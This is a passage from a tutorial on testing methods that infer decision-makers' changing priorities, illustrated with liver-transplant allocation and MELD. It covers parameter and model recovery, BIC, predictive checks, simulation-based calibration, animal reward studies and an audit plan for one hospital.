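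A habit the researcher isn't studying can also distort the other estimates if the model leaves it out. Wilson and Collins simulated people who learned from rewards but also favoured one side. A model without the side preference estimated the learning rate and alpha poorly, and adding the preference made both estimates much more accurate. A transplant centre might similarly favour patients who live nearby. If the method leaves out distance, it may treat those choices as noise and estimate alpha too low.

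Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a "best-case scenario", because the simulated choices come from the same model that the method assumes. Failure is therefore more informative than success, since a method that can't recover weights from data simulated from its own model has little chance of recovering them from a real centre's data.

### Could the data tell rival explanations apart?

Parameter recovery assumes that the model of the centre is correct. Model recovery tests whether the data are enough to distinguish that model from its rivals. The researcher simulates many records from each model, fits every model to every record, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that generated the record. These are invented results for 100 records from each of three models.

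| Model that produced the records | Constant weights chosen | Sudden switch chosen | Gradual drift chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| Sudden switch | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| Gradual drift | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Each row shows the results when the true model is known, but an auditor with one real record knows only which model won and wants to know which one produced the choices. If the three models were equally likely to begin with, a win for constant weights means a 64% chance (90/140) that the weights were constant. A win for the switch is stronger evidence, because it means an 84% chance (75/89) that the switch model produced the choices.

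Wilson and Collins call the table of these reversed probabilities the inversion matrix. In one of their examples, the comparison identified the simplest of five models every time and the most complex only 30% of the time. Yet a win for the simplest model gave only 54% confidence that it was the true one, because it also won on many records that the other models had produced. A win for the most complex model gave 97% confidence.

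The reversed probabilities depend on how plausible each model was beforehand. In the invented example, a win for gradual drift gives 70% confidence in that model if all three were equally likely beforehand. If the auditor initially thought there was an 80% chance of constant weights and a 10% chance of each alternative, the same win gives only 44%.

The comparison also needs a way to stop complex models from winning just because they are flexible. Wilson and Collins use the Bayesian information criterion:

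$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln L + k\ln T$$

Here $L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the choices, $k$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of choices. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. With 500 decisions, each extra parameter adds 6.2 to the BIC. A model of a sudden switch in the liver experiment would need eight more weights and a date for the switch, so it would have to raise $\ln L$ by about 28 to have a lower BIC than the model with constant weights.

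This suggests that the changes in that experiment would be hard to detect. B-IRL, which assumes constant weights, had an average divergence of 0.064 for the stepping agent. Over 500 decisions, a perfect model of the switch would therefore raise $\ln L$ by roughly 32, just enough for BIC to select that model. For the linear agent, the gain would be about 14, well below the 25 that a model with eight extra weights needs, so BIC would usually select the constant-weights model even though the agent's weights changed.

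Recent studies run such comparisons on a large scale. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* simulated 12 models with parameters estimated from real participants, and the comparison correctly identified nearly all of them. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* used seven models and 7,000 simulated data sets, which required 49,000 fits. It left out parameter values close to zero because a model with a bias near zero behaves just like a simpler model without the bias. Excluding these values is a sensible way to check that the comparison works, but it makes the results look better than they would for small effects. An auditor looking for a slight change in a centre's priorities should simulate small changes too.

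Model recovery can't show that the true model is among the candidates. If a centre's choices depend on something that none of the models includes, the comparison will still rank one of them first.

### Do the simulated choices look like the real ones?

A posterior predictive check tests a model directly against the real record. The researcher simulates many records from the fitted model and checks whether they have the same features as the real one. The most useful features to check are those the model was not fitted to match.

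Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, show why good prediction isn't enough. They simulated a learner who chose between two symbols, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 15 trials the reward rates swapped, and the learner gradually changed its choice. They then compared two simple models of the learner's behaviour. One repeated a choice after a reward and switched after a failure. The other tended to repeat the last choice regardless of reward. The repetition model predicted the next choice better, because the learner often made the same choice twice in a row. But when that model generated a whole series of choices by itself, it could not reproduce the reversal.

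They compare the repetition model to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. Such a forecast does better than chance but doesn't explain the weather. In their survey of recent papers, up to 82% of the studies that used computational models reported no simulations from them.

Wilson and Collins give an example of a wrong model that fits the data well. A simulated agent that couldn't see the cue on each trial learned which of three actions paid off best overall. A model that assumes the agent can see the cue gave this agent's choices a higher probability than the choices of agents that could see it, because the first agent's choices were less noisy. When Wilson and Collins simulated choices from the fitted model, its learning curve rose well above the agent's, which showed that the model was wrong.

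The liver methods need different versions of this check. NB-ICB doesn't model how a centre learns, so a simulation from it draws new choices from the fitted probabilities at each date. Those choices will follow the real trends quite closely because the method was fitted to them. Simulating from B-ICB is a harder test if the researcher supplies only the starting belief and the true reward parameter, then lets the agent learn from the rewards it receives. If the real centre took ten years to change and the simulated agents stop changing within one, B-ICB's model of learning is wrong.

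For NB-ICB, a researcher could look at groups of patients that the eight features do not identify. Suppose patients with liver cancer received 20% of 500 organs in the real record, but between 8% and 14% in nearly all the simulated records. The method does not capture something about cancer, even if it reproduces the share of organs going to the sickest patients.

There is no general rule for how close the match must be. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends using such checks alongside model comparison to see where a model departs from human behaviour. It also recommends simulating before collecting data, when a researcher can still change the experiment. An auditor can't change past allocations, but can simulate first to find out whether the record is long and varied enough to answer the question.

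A model can pass every check and still have the wrong weights, for instance if severity and waiting time always rise together.

### Is the stated uncertainty right?

Bayesian methods give a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. Hüyük and colleagues scored only the estimates, but an auditor also needs to know whether to trust the ranges. Simulation-based calibration is a way to check them:

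1. Draw a set of true weights from the method's prior.
2. Simulate choices from an agent with those weights.
3. Run the method on the choices and take, for example, 19 independent draws of one weight from its posterior distribution.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the true weight.
5. Repeat several hundred times.

If the method works correctly, each count from 0 to 19 should come up equally often. Once the choices are known, the true weight is one more draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. Too many counts near 0 and 19 mean the ranges are too narrow. If a method reported half the correct standard deviation, for instance, its 90% ranges would contain the true weight only 59% of the time.

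This check could show whether B-IRL's random search sometimes failed in the liver experiment, as suspected, because occasional failures would put the true weight outside the range far too often. B-ICB would probably have trouble with the check too, because it picks a single best estimate of the true reward parameter and of the starting belief, then draws belief trajectories as if both were certain. That leaves out some of the uncertainty, so its ranges are likely to be too narrow.

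Passing the check shows only that the ranges are right on average for agents drawn from the prior. NB-ICB's prior favours steps of about 0.007 per weight, so agents drawn from it would almost never jump as far as the stepping agent, whose weights jump by 0.06 on average. A researcher should also count how often the ranges contain the truth for agents that are unlikely under the prior, especially agents with sudden changes.

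### Simulated clinicians and simulated patients

*The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment* (2021) is a software package that produces synthetic medical records for testing methods like these. It models the patients and the clinicians separately, so a researcher can replace the clinician's decision rule without changing the patients' illness. This makes it easier to see which kinds of clinician a method works for. The researcher still has to decide which kinds to include, and the simulated patients have to respond to treatment as real ones would.

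Checking those responses is harder than checking the choices. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) studies simulators that predict what would happen under different treatments. It calls a simulator correct if, for every course of treatment, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have. Ordinary records can't establish this without strong assumptions, because doctors may choose treatments for unrecorded reasons. The paper therefore uses the records to look for cases where the simulator must be wrong.

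A simple version of the idea uses bounds from the economist Charles Manski. Suppose 30% of a group of patients received a transplant, and 60% of those survived a year. If everyone had received one, the other 70% might all have died or all have survived, so between 18% (0.3 × 0.6) and 88% of the whole group would have survived. A simulator that predicts 90% is wrong, however the doctors chose who received a transplant. One that predicts 80% might also be wrong, but we couldn't tell from these records.

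The test also has to allow for chance. With a standard inequality that Cornish and colleagues use, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be about 92% for 1,000 patients and 89% for 10,000, so the prediction of 90% would be rejected only in the larger study. They extend the limits to treatments given over many steps, and apply the test to a simulator of human physiology using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis.

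The liver experiment avoids part of this problem by using real patients. But its true weights came from the survival of patients whom surgeons had chosen to treat. If the surgeons used information that isn't in the record, the weights may not describe what a transplant does for other patients. That would make the simulated goal less realistic, but it wouldn't affect a test of whether a method can recover the weights.

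### What happened when MELD arrived?

Hüyük and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the choices themselves. They fitted NB-ICB to their sample of 2,500 real transplants, giving it the patient who received each organ and two others on the waiting list, and followed each feature's importance, meaning its share of the total weight. The results broadly matched three known events:

| Event | Change in importance |
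|---|---|
| MELD score introduced in 2002 | INR and creatinine rose during the 2000s |
| More patients given priority for conditions MELD doesn't measure | INR and creatinine fell towards the end of the decade |
| Limit on this extra priority in 2015 | INR and creatinine rose again |

The method did not have these dates as input, so it could not have built them into the pattern. INR and creatinine were also natural features to examine because they have the largest coefficients in the MELD formula. Hüyük and colleagues add that the weights shifted towards favouring patients with higher values, as MELD would imply.

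Bilirubin, the third laboratory value in MELD, did not rise in importance until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that clinicians noticed it later because it has a smaller coefficient and because patients became sicker over time. This is possible, but a feature with a small coefficient can still be important. The formula uses logarithms, with coefficients of 3.78 for bilirubin and 11.2 for INR, so a tenfold rise in bilirubin adds 8.7 points, while a doubling of INR adds 7.8. Another possibility is that a method fitted to raw bilirubin values poorly approximates a rule based on their logarithm.

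The strength of this evidence is hard to quantify. If each feature were equally likely to rise or fall in each of the three periods, independently of the others, at least two of the three MELD features would follow the full pattern by chance about 4% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because sicker patients tend to have worse values on several tests at once, and because the researchers matched the periods to events after seeing the results. They warn that using the method to "fish for and explain any trends found" would not be valid, and that the relevant dates should be known in advance. By that standard, the rise after 2002 is reasonable evidence, but the explanation for bilirubin is only a hypothesis.

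The fall in INR's share late in the decade may be due to another feature gaining weight, because the importances must add up to 100%. If INR has 30% of the total and the other weights grow by half of that total, INR's share drops to 20% although its own weight hasn't changed. Centres may also have kept following MELD closely, with extra points for liver cancer, which aren't among the eight features. The method would then correctly show a weaker link between laboratory values and choices, but it would be wrong to conclude that centres cared less about those values.

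The simulated introduction and withdrawal of MELD provides some support for the real-data analysis, because it used a record of the same length. NB-ICB and change-point detection with five periods tied in that test, with belief errors of about 0.31. The size of the errors suggests that Hüyük and colleagues compared weights scaled to add up to 1. If so, the best fixed estimate puts all the weight on waiting time, which is right for two thirds of the record, with an error of 0.667. Both methods did far better, so they must have followed the changes. But the simulated clinicians switched completely and at once, which real ones are unlikely to have done.

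As a simple control on the real data, the researcher could shuffle the order of the 2,500 decisions and fit the method again. Any trend in the shuffled record must be due to chance, so repeating this many times would show how large a rise chance can produce. Shuffling would not rule out the possibility that a trend in the real data came from a change in the kinds of patients on the list.

### Comparing inferred rewards with brain signals

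Animal researchers can sometimes compare an inferred reward with a physical measurement. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed data from mice that explored an arena with no food or other explicit reward. The data described the mice's behaviour as a sequence of short movements, such as grooming and sniffing, and included a recording of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward. Using only the behaviour, Wu and colleagues inferred a reward for each transition between ten kinds of movement. The average inferred reward and the average dopamine level had a correlation of about 0.3.

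Unlike a transplant record, this comparison includes a measurement, dopamine, that doesn't come from the choices. But a correlation of 0.3 means that dopamine and the inferred reward share only about 9% of their variation. It is hard to know how much errors in the method contribute to this weak correlation. If dopamine had a correlation of 0.5 with what the mouse found rewarding, and the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.6 with it, the correlation between the two would typically be 0.3. Several rewards can also fit the same behaviour, and Wu and colleagues don't claim to have found a unique true one.

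They also compared the full distribution of inferred rewards with that of dopamine levels, and a model that allows a skewed distribution matched best. This result is less independent because they chose the skewed shape partly based on earlier findings about dopamine.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, checked inferred rewards against something the experimenters controlled, the location of the water. Thirsty mice moved through a branching maze with water at one of its 64 end points. The inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.4 with an ideal map that put all the reward for water-seeking at the water port and all the reward for home-seeking at the home cage. However, Wang and colleagues had first sorted the mice's paths into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration. Paths in the water-seeking group headed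 for the water by definition, so it isn't surprising that a method found a reward there.

For a transplant centre, the nearest equivalent might be to ask surgeons to choose between pairs of invented patients whose severity and waiting time vary independently. The researcher could then compare those choices with the method's predictions. Surgeons may choose differently in practice, but their answers wouldn't depend on which patients happened to be on the list.

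### A test plan for one hospital

Suppose a hospital has a record of 5,000 organ allocations over ten years, each with six recorded features and three candidates. Under a guideline from year six, its surgeons were supposed to give more weight to severity. An auditor plans to use NB-ICB to find out whether they did, and could test the method as follows.

Before fitting anything, the auditor writes down what counts as success, which is a rise of at least 0.10 in severity's share of the total weight from the two years before the guideline to the two years after it. They also list the features they expect not to change.

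The auditor fits simple models to the real choices to get realistic weights and a realistic alpha, then uses these to simulate six kinds of decision-maker on the real organs and candidates.

| Simulated decision-maker | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Constant weights | How often the method reports a change that didn't happen |
| Constant weights, including one on frailty, which isn't recorded and becomes more closely linked to severity | Whether a change in the patients looks like a change in priorities |
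| Sudden switch on the guideline's date | Whether the method finds and dates an abrupt change |
| Gradual drift over three years | Whether it finds a slow one |
| Bayesian learner that sees each result a year late | Whether delayed learning distorts the estimates |
| Two teams with different fixed weights, one of which grows | Whether a change in staff looks like learning |

Predictive checks then show which of these agents could have produced the real record. The auditor adjusts any agent whose choices differ greatly from the hospital's. An agent that reproduces the real trend with fixed weights is especially important, because it offers another explanation for the trend.

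The test needs enough simulation runs to detect small differences between methods. If the difference in KL divergence between two methods varies by about 0.02 from run to run, detecting an average difference of 0.005 takes about 64 runs per agent. With four methods, this comes to 1,536 fits. The comparison should include a method with constant weights, one that fits each period separately, and a version of NB-ICB with a different prior.

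At 20 dates spread over the record, the auditor pauses each agent and calculates its true choice probabilities for 1,000 new sets of candidates from that year's waiting list. The auditor then swaps waiting times between patients, has a clinician remove any impossible combinations, and repeats the calculation.

The main score is the KL divergence, which the auditor reports separately for recorded contexts, new contexts, contexts with swapped waiting times, and the six months after the guideline. The auditor compares every score with that of the best policy that never changes. For the weights, they report the error in severity's share and how often the 90% ranges contain the true value. A model-recovery table shows how often the auditor can identify the right kind of change from the data. The auditor also tests prediction separately on withheld real decisions.

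A report of the test should include what could change the result, including each agent's alpha and noise level, whether the methods were given these values, the random seeds, every failed run, and any settings the auditor adjusted. The auditor should make those adjustments using a separate set of simulated agents.

The auditor can use these results to interpret a rise in the real record. If the method reports no rise in any of the 64 records from agents with constant weights, its false-alarm rate for such agents is probably below 5%. But if it reports a rise in 30 of the 64 records where only the link between frailty and severity changed, the hospital's surgeons may have had the same priorities all along. The auditor would then need data on frailty before concluding that they had followed the guideline.
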